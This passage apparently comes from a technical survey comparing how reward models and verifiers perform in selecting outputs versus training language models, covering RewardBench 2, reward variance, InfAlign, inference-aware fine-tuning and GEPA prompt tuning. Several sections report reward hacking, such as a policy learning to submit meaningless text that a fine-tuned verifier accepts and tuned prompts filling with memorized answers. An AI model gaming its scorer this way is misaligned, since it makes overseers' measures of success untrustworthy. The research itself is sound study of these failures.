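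They also trained a policy using a verifier trained on only 5,000 attempts. They describe the verifier as comparable in selection but worse in AUC and calibration. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the policy solved 21.0% of problems, compared with 33.0% after training on SWE-RM's score alone. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the figures were 15.0% and 31.3%.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a measure of the best systems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact problem details for some tasks. OpenAI had also audited some of the tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct patches. The successor, SWE-Bench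 Pro, had similar problems, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports repairing or retiring 66% of its tasks. These problems affect SWE-RM's absolute scores more than the comparison between verifiers A and B, because the same tests graded both.

### A benchmark that predicted selection better than training

Developers can't do a full training run with every candidate reward model, so they often rely on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts and tests how well it predicts a reward model's results both in training a model and in picking its outputs. On most prompts, a reward model passes if it scores the one correct answer above three incorrect ones.

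To test selection, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not with reinforcement learning. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average performance of their picks on seven standard tests. The team deliberately used a fairly weak generator, because stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice mattered little. The benchmark may therefore be a poorer guide to selection from a strong model.

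For the training test, they trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are two collections of preference data. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared.

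| Reward model built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

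Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family, were trained on prompts like those used in PPO, and scored at least 49.8 on the benchmark. All nine produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about as good as the DPO model. Their selection results varied much more, from 48.0 to 53.8, and had almost no correlation with the PPO results (about −0.1). The benchmark was useful for identifying very bad reward models but not for ranking the decent ones for training.

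The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the best of the 17 at selecting outputs, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty and still found a gap between the two groups. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups contain only five reward models in total.

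Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so the mismatch comes from their later training. The Llama-based reward models had already picked the best answers from the same Tulu model that PPO started with, so an inability to rank Tulu's answers doesn't explain their failure.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a reward model with a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't always produce a better chat model, and that how easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. In its experiments, policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

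### Scores that are accurate but too close together

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation for how an accurate scorer can be slow to train a policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. They measure these distances with reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the outputs a policy writes for a prompt:

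Var(r) = E[(r(x, y) − average score for x)²].

The coding assistant from earlier repairs a bug 20% of the time. Suppose a scorer gives every right patch 0.55 and every wrong one 0.45. It ranks patches perfectly, so the best of sixteen is right 97% of the time. But with β = 0.5, ideal training multiplies the odds of a right patch by only e^0.2, or 1.22, which raises the success rate from 20% to 23%. Scores of 1 and 0 would raise it to 65%. Training also starts more slowly with the narrower scores, because the gradient of the expected reward is a tenth as large.

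Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each output, that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. A reward model that misorders almost every pair of outputs can train the policy quickly if it gives one good output a much higher score. In best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

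In their main experiment, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward while training Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They trained five smaller reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's outputs and other models' outputs. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but true reward rose more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models with higher variance.

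The five smaller reward models also show how a standard accuracy test can mislead. The one trained only on Pythia's outputs correctly ordered 66% of pairs of Pythia's outputs and 63% of pairs from other models. For the one trained only on other models' outputs, the figures were 59% and 76%. This second model would have scored higher on a benchmark made from other models' outputs, although its rewards for Pythia's outputs had half the variance of the first model's.

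After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on other models' outputs at −0.51. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, since one was designed to have high accuracy and low variance. High variance also didn't correct a reward model's errors. For the first few passes, some of the smaller reward models raised true reward faster than training on the true reward itself did, but with longer training their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

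Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the scorer, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. Razin and colleagues found this with four public reward models and several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. This dependence may also explain the weak PPO results with Llama-based reward models. If those models ranked Tulu's answers correctly but gave them similar scores, they would select well and train slowly. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved at first and later exploited its reward model would still have shown the early gain. The small gains therefore fit slow learning better than exploitation, but measuring the variance of the scores on Tulu's answers would test this more directly.

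The low-variance explanation has limits. The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would restore the spacing in the 0.55 and 0.45 example, though it would also magnify any noise in closely spaced scores. Low variance also doesn't explain why verifier B made training collapse, since B gave many failed attempts high scores.

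### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

In one case in mathematics, making a verifier more accurate made training less stable. Rule-based verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject right answers written in an unexpected form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, found that these verifiers rejected 14% of right answers on average, and a larger share when the answers came from stronger models. The team therefore had a language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected.

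The first model had 1.5 billion parameters and no special training for the task. Among answers the rules had rejected, it accepted 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of those it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 62% and 73%.

Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each version as the second check on its answers. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations, but the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct did not rise. The policy had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted. Accuracy then fell and training collapsed. Training with the original, less accurate verifier didn't have this problem.

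The run with the fine-tuned verifier did well before it collapsed. Its best checkpoint averaged 58.1% on six mathematics tests, almost the same as the 58.3% with the original verifier and above the 55.1% with rules alone. A third verifier, far more accurate than either, reached 57.8%. Stopping early would have avoided most of the damage, provided the developer had an outside evaluator to show when to stop.

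Huang and colleagues then tested several kinds of deceptive answers on the verifiers directly. Fine-tuning had made the verifier easier to fool with five of the six kinds they highlight. The success rate of the sixth, long strings of nonsense, fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, even though the policy had learned to use nonsense during training. Testing a fixed set of attacks therefore did not fully show what a policy would find. Two verifiers that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning resisted nearly all the attacks.

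All of these verifiers are given the correct answer, so they couldn't select outputs at deployment. The study also doesn't directly compare training with selection. It does show that even a test on the right kind of problem can miss the errors that matter most in training. Ordinary test answers rarely include meaningless text, but a policy can learn to produce it every time.

### Training a scorer on the policy's own candidates

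A scorer can also get better at selection while its benchmark results get worse. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built small scorers for models that describe images. The first versions learned to prefer a real caption to a copy with one altered fact, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. When these scorers picked among 16 captions from a model, the chosen captions mentioned objects that weren't in the image about as often as the model's greedy output did.

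Li and colleagues then trained a scorer on 3,462 pairs of the model's own answers, one right and one wrong according to automatic checks. The scorer's picks reduced the rate of captions that named absent objects by 5.1 percentage points compared with greedy output. But the scorer was only 61.5% accurate on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences between answers to questions about images, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two of the earlier scorers.

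When a similar scorer chose among twelve generated images, its picks passed an automatic check 5.4 points more often than random picks. In both cases, the check that labelled the training pairs also measured the result. The gains show that each scorer learned to predict its check, but not that people would find the captions or images better overall. When the models answered questions instead of writing captions, the new scorer selected no better than one of the earlier ones.

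The new scorer's advantage in selection didn't carry over to training either. Li and colleagues used different scorers to choose pairs of the captioning model's own outputs, then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. The share of captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs chosen by an earlier scorer, to 41.4% with pairs chosen by the new one, and to 41.2% with random pairs. These differences are small, and Li and colleagues say the choice of scorer has yet to show a clear effect in training.

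Across several captioning and question-answering tasks, they found that a scorer's benchmark accuracy didn't predict how much it improved selection. The 0.87 correlation from RewardBench 2 doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because it comes from 113 reward models of widely varying quality. A benchmark can separate good scorers from bad ones without reliably ranking a few of similar quality. Even among the 17 in the PPO experiment, a reward model that scored 66.7 selected worse than one that scored 60.0.

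### Choosing a scorer for each job

Of the seventeen reward models in the PPO experiment, the one that produced the best policy ranked only tenth as a selector, and the best selector ranked fifteenth for training. A developer who uses one scorer for both jobs could therefore get worse results in one of them. Training with the first model and selecting with the second looks better, but nobody tested that combination. The selection results are for answers from the Tulu model before PPO, so a developer would need to check the selector again on the trained policy's answers.

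Building the two scorers differently may also make sense. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) evaluated code verifiers separately for each job, using top-choice accuracy as a guide to best-of-n and full-ranking accuracy as a guide to reinforcement learning. For programs that were hard to tell apart, it recommends one training method for verifiers that select and another for verifiers that rank. The study didn't train policies with these verifiers, and a ranking measure can't detect when correctly ordered scores are too close together.

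Using separate scorers also resolves a conflict between two pieces of advice. For training, Malik and colleagues recommend building a scorer from a model closely related to the policy, and copying the method behind a high-scoring reward model instead of using that model directly. For selection, Eisenstein and colleagues' results support using a scorer with a different origin, because it is less likely to share the training scorer's errors. A developer who uses one scorer for both jobs has to give up one of these advantages.

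SWE-RM shows that one scorer can sometimes work well for both training and selection, so separate scorers aren't always worth the extra resources. To check whether they are, a developer can test a training scorer in a short reinforcement-learning run and a selection scorer on samples from the resulting policy, using the same outside evaluator to grade both tests.

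## Training a model for the selection step it will meet

Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, even when users will receive the best of several. Nakano and colleagues suggested changing the training objective to allow for later selection, and *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) works out how to do so for models trained on preferences. Developers usually judge such a model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which one of its answers beats one from the original model. This compares single answers, so it is the wrong measure if users see the winner of four samples.

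### The objective and its solution

InfAlign compares the two models after selection:

maximize W(T(π) beats T(π_ref)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

T is the selection procedure, such as best-of-4. W is the probability that the answer selected from the trained model's samples scores higher than the one selected from the original model's, with ties counting half. The penalty applies to the model before selection because people may also use the model in other ways. If the penalty applied to the selected answers instead, a change of variables would reduce the problem to ordinary training.

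Balashankar and colleagues proved that the best policy also solves the usual KL-regularized problem, but with a different reward R:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β), where R(y) = ∂W/∂π(y) at π = π*.

A developer can therefore keep the usual training algorithm and change only the reward. A suitable reward exists for any target policy, since β · log(π*/π_ref) always works. The formula for R is more informative because it rewards an answer by how much the win rate after selection would rise if the model wrote that answer slightly more often. But R depends on the best policy, which depends on R, and solving for both is impractical for a real language model.

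The practical algorithm approximates R in three steps:

1. Calibrate: sample 100 answers to each training prompt from the original model, and replace every raw score with the share of those answers that it beats. This gives the percentile u.
2. Transform: apply a function Φ(u) that suits the selection procedure.
3. Train: use Φ(u) as the reward in PPO, with the usual KL penalty.

The percentile keeps the order of the scores, which is all best-of-n needs, and puts all prompts on one scale. With 100 samples, the estimated percentiles for a prompt are all within 0.14 of the true ones with 95% probability.

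For best-of-4 and a policy that has barely changed, the formula for R reduces to a constant plus (16/7) · u⁷. Moving an answer from the 50th percentile to the 60th adds 0.02 to u⁷, while moving it from the 90th to the 100th adds 0.52. The ideal function changes as the policy improves, so Balashankar and colleagues computed it numerically. They found that the simpler function e^(10u) did almost as well for best-of-4.

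They also studied the worst of n, which is what an attacker gets by asking n times and keeping the most harmful answer. The function −e^(−10u) worked almost as well as the ideal one for the worst of four.

### One bug with four possible patches

Suppose the coding assistant writes one of four patches for a bug, each with probability 25%. The training scorer gives them these scores:

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
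|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −3 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Percentile u | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| e^(10u) | 3.5 | 43 | 518 | 6,311 |
| −e^(−10u) | −0.287 | −0.024 | −0.002 | −0.0002 |

The excellent patch scores higher than the other three and ties with itself, so its percentile is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. Calibration removes the uneven gaps between the raw scores.

This comparison of two policies ignores the KL penalty. A steady policy always writes the good patch, and an erratic one writes the excellent patch half the time and the poor patch otherwise. The steady policy has the higher average percentile, 0.625 against 0.5. But with e^(10u) as the reward, the erratic policy has the higher average reward, 3,157 against 518. Ranking the erratic policy higher suits best-of-4, which returns the excellent patch from the erratic policy 94% of the time and never from the steady one.

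With −e^(−10u), the steady policy again scores higher, at −0.002 against −0.143. When someone keeps the worst of four patches, the erratic policy gives them the poor one 94% of the time.

The KL penalty rules out such extreme policies. The next table shows the best policy for each reward when β is set so that the policy moves 0.2 nats.

| Reward | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Best of 4 is excellent | Worst of 4 is poor |
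|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 68% | 68% |
| u | 8.0% | 14.8% | 27.2% | 50.0% | 94% | 29% |
| e^(10u) | 14.5% | 14.6% | 16.2% | 54.7% | 96% | 47% |
| −e^(−10u) | 2.6% | 28.2% | 34.3% | 34.9% | 82% | 10% |

Training on e^(10u) hardly distinguishes the poor patch from the good one, because neither is likely to be selected. The policy uses almost all of its 0.2 nats to make the excellent patch more likely. If it is trained on −e^(−10u) instead, it uses them to remove the poor patch.

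### Gains on dialogue and summaries

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with PaLM-2 S as both the policy and the basis of the reward models. They used Bai and colleagues' preference data on helpful and harmless dialogue, and preference data on Reddit summaries. They compared it with PPO using the raw reward, IPO (which targets the single-answer win rate), and two methods that train a model to imitate best-of-n.

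In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) also fine-tune a model to mimic best-of-n, so that one sample can replace the compute-intensive selection step. InfAlign instead keeps the selection step and trains the model for it.

Compared with the best baseline, InfAlign raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries. For harmlessness, it raised the worst-of-4 win rate by up to 5%. The gains on helpfulness and summaries were larger with 32 samples. Calibration without transformation or selection matched the baselines on summaries and beat them on both dialogue tasks.

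A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged which answers won. It was trained on the same preference datasets as the training reward models, and its choices matched 76 to 78% of the human preferences in them. The gains therefore hold under a second scorer, but that scorer may share errors with the first. The paper doesn't make clear which of the two scorers selected the answer from each set of samples. If PaLM-2 M did, the gains also held when the selector changed, which would be a harder test.

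Balashankar and colleagues proved that, if no two answers tie, the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence is the same for every scorer and every original model. This lets them choose Φ with a toy simulation. The trade-off is the same because the scorer's own ranking defines a win. Even a scorer that ranked answers at random would give the same curve, so the theory can't show whether the selected answers are good.

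### Later methods and their selectors

*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) treats the selector and the reward as separate scorers. In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 2B was trained to solve competition mathematics problems. During training, a learned verifier picked one of 32 solutions, and an exact check of the final answer supplied the reward.

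If the winner is correct, the update raises its probability and lowers the probability of solutions that the verifier would rank above it. If the winner is wrong, the update does the opposite. The policy therefore learns to avoid wrong solutions that the verifier prefers to correct ones.

This training raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. Accuracy on single attempts rose just as much, from 22% to 26%, so part of the gain may come from better individual solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's score did poorly, which Chow and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

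Balashankar and colleagues object that this objective has no KL penalty, which makes its ideal solution degenerate. In practice, Chow and colleagues added a penalty, but it pulled the policy toward a moving average of its own recent versions rather than the original model.

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, weight each training example by how much it would change the result after selection. With a perfect selector, the success rate on a problem is pass@n, or 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of solving it in one attempt. In reinforcement learning, the weight is the derivative of that rate,

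n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With n = 16, a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets a weight of 7.4, and one it solves half the time gets 0.0005. Ordinary training gives both a weight of 1.

In a reinforcement-learning test on mathematics, training for 16 attempts raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers, a similar weighting for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6%, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. The gains with majority voting were smaller. A vote among 64 answers was right 23.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and between 24.9% and 26.2% after training for a vote, each with a standard error of about two points.

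For best-of-n with graded scores, an answer's weight is n · uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of answers that score lower. Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this only on a model that generates proteins. They used one formula, based on how strongly a protein repels water, both to compute the reward and to pick the winners. In the harder of the two tasks, training for best-of-4 lowered the average score of a single protein from 7.26 to 5.82 but raised the best of 32 from 8.89 to 9.94.

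These methods usually need about as many samples per prompt in training as at deployment. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, reduce that cost by extrapolating. They take the top quarter of the scores for a prompt, assume that this part of the distribution follows a normal curve, and estimate

expected best of N ≈ μ + c · σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the top quarter. The constant c grows with N, from about 1 for 16 samples to about 2.7 for 128. Training then raises this estimate, using only the samples in the top quarter to compute the reward signal.

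They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on general instructions with 64 samples per prompt. One reward model supplied the reward, picked the winners and measured the result. The average score for the best of 128 was:

| Training method | Best of 128 |
|---|---|
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 12.1 |
| Chow and colleagues' method | 12.0 |
| Ousherovitch and Tewari's method | 12.5 |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | 13.1 |
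| Extrapolation from the top quarter | 13.7 |

The fourth row is GRPO's usual form, so it is the more relevant baseline. It beat both older methods designed for best-of-n. Li and colleagues implemented those methods themselves and simplified them to fit a shared training setup. For instance, their version of Chow and colleagues' method uses one scorer as both selector and reward, which removes the original's main advantage.

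An outside judge, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, confirmed only part of the improvement. By the reward model's scores, the new method's selected answers beat those from GRPO without the division on 78.4% of 250 prompts, and those from normal GRPO on 62.8%. The judge preferred them on 60.8% and 54.4%, respectively. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 54.4% about one time in five. Random errors by any judge would also be expected to shrink the measured advantage somewhat.

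The methods make different assumptions about who picks the answer:

| Method | Reward in training | Assumed selector | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balashankar and colleagues | Preference reward model, as a percentile | The same reward model | Larger model trained on the same preference data |
| Chow and colleagues | Exact check | A learned verifier or the exact check | Exact check |
| Ousherovitch and Tewari | Exact check, or a formula for proteins | A perfect selector, a majority vote or the formula | The same check or formula |
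| Li and colleagues | Preference reward model | The same reward model | The same reward model and an outside judge |

### When a different scorer picks the answer

Chow and colleagues tested what happens when the selector changes after training. They trained some models with the exact check as the selector, then let the learned verifier pick. These models beat the original but did substantially worse than the model trained with the learned verifier. Training with the learned verifier also helped little when the exact check did the picking. It hardly raised pass@32, while training with the exact check raised it from 60.0% to 67.0%.

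The patch checker from earlier, which approves 90% of right patches and 10% of wrong ones, helps explain this. Suppose training could raise the assistant's success rate on a bug from 20% to 50%. With a perfect selector and sixteen samples, users would get a right patch 97% of the time before the improvement and almost always after it. Training for that selector therefore gives the improvement very little weight. With the imperfect checker, the same improvement would raise users' success rate from 69% to 90%. A model trained for a perfect selector can therefore stop improving on problems where more right answers among the samples would still improve a real selector's results.

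Training on e^(10u) has another drawback in the four-patch example. The policy writes the poor patch 14.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% when trained on u. This does little harm while the selector filters out poor patches. If a company installs a new selector that picks no better than random, users receive the poor patch at those same rates. If the new selector rates the poor patch highest, users receive it 47% of the time with the policy trained on e^(10u), compared with 29% with the policy trained on u.

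Changing the number of samples seems to matter less than changing the scorer. The model that Chow and colleagues trained for 32 samples did better than the original at every sample count from 1 to 32. Balashankar and colleagues' functions for best-of-2 and best-of-4 both beat the other methods with 2, 4 and 32 samples. Li and colleagues got their best results by setting N to 128 in the training formula, even when they later picked from 512 samples. Setting N to 512 cut the gain over GRPO without the division from 1.52 to 0.46, probably because 64 samples give little information about such rare scores.

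In the worst-of-n case, the developer doesn't choose the selector. InfAlign trains the model on the assumption that an attacker prefers the answers the harmlessness reward model scores lowest. But an attacker who wants working instructions for a particular crime may prefer an answer that the reward model scores as fairly safe, and the training gives little protection against that.

### Training for the scores that are least reliable

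Rewarding the highest percentiles helps only if the scorer scores those answers accurately. Suppose the top 1% of the original model's answers by score are exploits that users would hate. We can then compare ideal training on u with ideal training on e^(10u), where each moves the policy by one nat.

| Policy | Share of exploits | Best of 4 is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 4% |
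| Trained on u | 7% | 25% |
| Trained on e^(10u) | 17% | 54% |

If the top 1% were excellent answers instead, the same figures would represent a large benefit, because the transformation amplifies whatever the scorer ranks first. Chow and colleagues saw signs that learned verifiers are unreliable at the top of their rankings. When the verifier picked from the original model's samples, the accuracy of its picks eventually fell as the number of samples grew, especially when the samples were more random.

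Calibration doesn't correct a wrong ranking. Balashankar and colleagues report that it makes reward models more robust, based on an experiment in which they added a stock phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred answers in the training data. They then tested the models on pairs where the worse answer had the phrase, and the calibrated models were more accurate. But they also prove that exact calibration can't reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt, so an exploit with the highest raw score still has the highest percentile. The improvement must therefore come from how they trained the calibrated models.

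Outside evaluation can reveal such a failure after training, but Chow and colleagues' design discourages it during training. The learned verifier picks the winning solution, but an exact check determines the reward, so a policy that fools the verifier with a wrong solution earns no reward. The company could train the coding assistant the same way, with the learned estimator picking one of sixteen patches and the hidden tests determining the reward. The policy could still learn to exploit gaps in the tests, and the company would have to know before training which estimator it will later use.

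## A research agent's prompts tuned under one verifier and scored by another

Developers who can't retrain a model can still optimize its prompt, here meaning the standing instructions it reads before every task. Automatic methods try a prompt, score the results, revise the prompt and repeat. The scorer that guides the revisions takes the place of the training scorer, and a prompt can adapt to that scorer's errors just as a policy can.

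In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. One prompt instructs an orchestrator, which plans the work, and another instructs a researcher, which does the searching. The orchestrator and researcher both run on GPT-5.4, whose parameters stayed the same.

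### How the prompts changed

The verifier scores each report as

answer × (0.25 · links + 0.30 · relevance + 0.30 · support + 0.15 · numbering).

The answer term is 1 if the report gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. The other terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how many citations have working links, how many lead to a relevant page, how many lead to a page that supports the specific claim, and whether the numbering is correct. Programs check links and numbering, while small OpenAI models judge relevance and support.

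The optimizer was GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had introduced as an alternative to reinforcement learning. At each step, GEPA takes a pair of prompts from its pool and runs the agent with them on three training tasks. A second model, the reflector (here GPT-5.5), reads the agent's steps, the scores and written feedback on each part of the reward, then rewrites one of the two prompts. If the new pair scores better on those three tasks, GEPA tests it on the validation tasks and adds it to the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the pair with the highest average validation score.

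Because the reflector reads the training questions, it can copy their answers into the prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a prompt tuned with GEPA grew from 5 lines to 103 as it filled with lessons about individual tasks, and it lowered performance on other tasks. Lumer and colleagues therefore grouped questions by source article and put each group in a single set, so that no topic appeared in more than one. They used 24 questions for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing.

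The best prompts raised the validation reward by 0.202 but the test reward by only 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781. Two more tuning runs raised the test reward by 0.130 and 0.112. The winner's curse probably explains much of the gap between the validation and test gains, because GEPA picked the highest of seven noisy averages.

Nearly half the text of the winning prompts was memorized answers. Deleting them left what the paper calls the recipe. It tells the agent to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. The mean reward on 100 test tasks was 0.684 for the starting prompts, 0.731 for the recipe and 0.767 for the best prompts.

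Lumer and colleagues conclude that the recipe accounts for most of the gain, and that the remaining 0.036 could be chance. But the recipe's gain of 0.047 could also be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.011 to 0.106. Only the full difference of 0.083 between the starting and best prompts is clearly above zero. The paper also calls the recipe hand-written, but it came from the optimized prompts, so the test doesn't show that a person would have found the same rules without the search.

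### Four forms of one verifier

To find out what makes a gain transfer, the team tuned prompts under four versions of the verifier, with two runs for each. They then scored all the resulting prompts on 120 test tasks using one canonical verifier, identical to the first version in the table.

| Version used for tuning | Validation gain, same version | Test gain, canonical verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained scores, feedback on each dimension | +0.118 | +0.075 |
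| Only three score levels | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Three scoring passes, averaged | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| One number instead of feedback on each dimension | +0.040 | −0.021 |

Finer scores and repeated scoring didn't improve transfer. Reducing the feedback to a single number made average transfer negative, but this average comes from only two runs. In one, GEPA accepted no new prompt, so there was no gain to transfer. In the other, the reported mean and spread imply that reward changed by about −0.04. The change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across tasks in the 500-task test, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 for 120 tasks. A change of −0.04 is therefore too small to establish that single-number feedback makes prompts worse.

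Lumer and colleagues call the difference between validation and test gains a "gaming gap" and conclude that weak verifiers lead to more gaming. But the gap was 0.043 even for the first version, where the same verifier measured both gains. New tasks and the winner's curse can produce such a gap without gaming. The other gaps are larger, between 0.049 and 0.071, but variation between runs can explain the difference.

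All four versions also use the same underlying judges, so they probably share most of their errors. The experiment is therefore a better test of how feedback guides revision than of whether gains hold under a scorer with different errors.

### Why the form of the feedback might matter

A total score doesn't show what went wrong in a report. A report with the right answer can score 0.70 because none of the cited pages supports its claim, or because half of them do but the numbering is wrong. Lumer and colleagues suggest that a reflector can write a useful general rule only when the feedback identifies the failure. This explanation is a conjecture, because they changed the form of the feedback but didn't test whether the reflector derived its rules from the named failures.

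*Feedback Descent* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same idea. Under certain assumptions, written feedback shows an optimizer which direction to move, while a search guided only by scores slows exponentially as the number of relevant dimensions grows.

Experiments in *MoMHa* (2026), which optimized the instructions and code around a model for text classification, complicate this explanation. The best accuracy was 41.0% with scores alone, 34.9% with scores and written summaries, and 57.0% with full records of each attempt. *MoMHa* suggests that the summaries hid which step had failed, so adding written summaries to scores isn't enough.

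In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) put wrong reference answers into the feedback and found no significant loss of accuracy on three sets of reasoning problems, though their tests could have missed small losses. They think tuning mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short.

A single score can also be enough if the optimizer sees many scored attempts. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha et al., 2025) describes an optimizer for image prompts that compares high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones to infer what the scorer rewards. With 160 scored prompts, it beat the other methods that had no description of the reward. GEPA, given only scores, did worse on three of four rewards than picking the best of many paraphrases. The research agent's scalar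 runs may therefore have failed because GEPA made poor use of the scores, not because the scores contained too little information.

### A judge from another company

OpenAI models wrote the reports, revised the prompts and judged the citations, so the measured gain might reflect preferences they share. Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 test tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the OpenAI judges on the same tasks.

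With 12 tasks and the variation seen in the main test, each gain has a standard error of about 0.09, so neither is distinguishable from zero. The check provides no evidence that the gain disappears under Claude, but it has too few tasks to show that the gain persists. Detecting a true gain of 0.079 with 80% probability would take about 130 tasks. Even then, the two companies' judges could share errors.

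The links give better evidence because a program checks them. On 200 test tasks, the share of working links rose by 0.086. Given the reward's weights, that rise accounts for roughly a quarter of the improvement in citation quality, and judge bias can't explain that part.

One author also labelled 48 claim-citation pairs by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The published comparison covers 45 of them.

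| Judge | Relevance: agreement | Relevance: kappa | Support: agreement | Support: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judges | 77.8% | 0.23 | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 0.46 | 80.0% | 0.61 |

The kappa of 0.23 is low partly because the sample contained almost no irrelevant pages. In all ten disagreements, the OpenAI judge rejected a page that the person considered relevant. Together with the published kappa, this implies that the person marked 43 of the 45 pages relevant. The sample therefore shows that the judge is too strict about relevant pages, but two irrelevant pages are too few to estimate how often it accepts irrelevant ones.

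For support, 80% agreement on 45 pairs is compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 89%. In seven of the nine disagreements, the OpenAI judge was too lenient. The gain would be inflated if this leniency favoured the tuned prompts over the starting ones, but pooling all the pairs makes this impossible to check.

### A grid for testing transfer

A developer can test transfer with a grid like the one researchers used for translation metrics, but with a row for each scorer that guided the tuning. For each row, the developer tunes prompts with that scorer, preferably in several runs, keeping the model, optimizer and budget the same across rows. The developer then runs the tuned prompts on test tasks on new topics, stores the outputs, and grades the same outputs with every scorer. Each cell shows the gain over the starting prompt.

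The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tuned on | Graded by A | Graded by B | Graded by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +7 | +1 |
| B | +6 | +9 | 0 |
| C | +4 | +4 | +5 |

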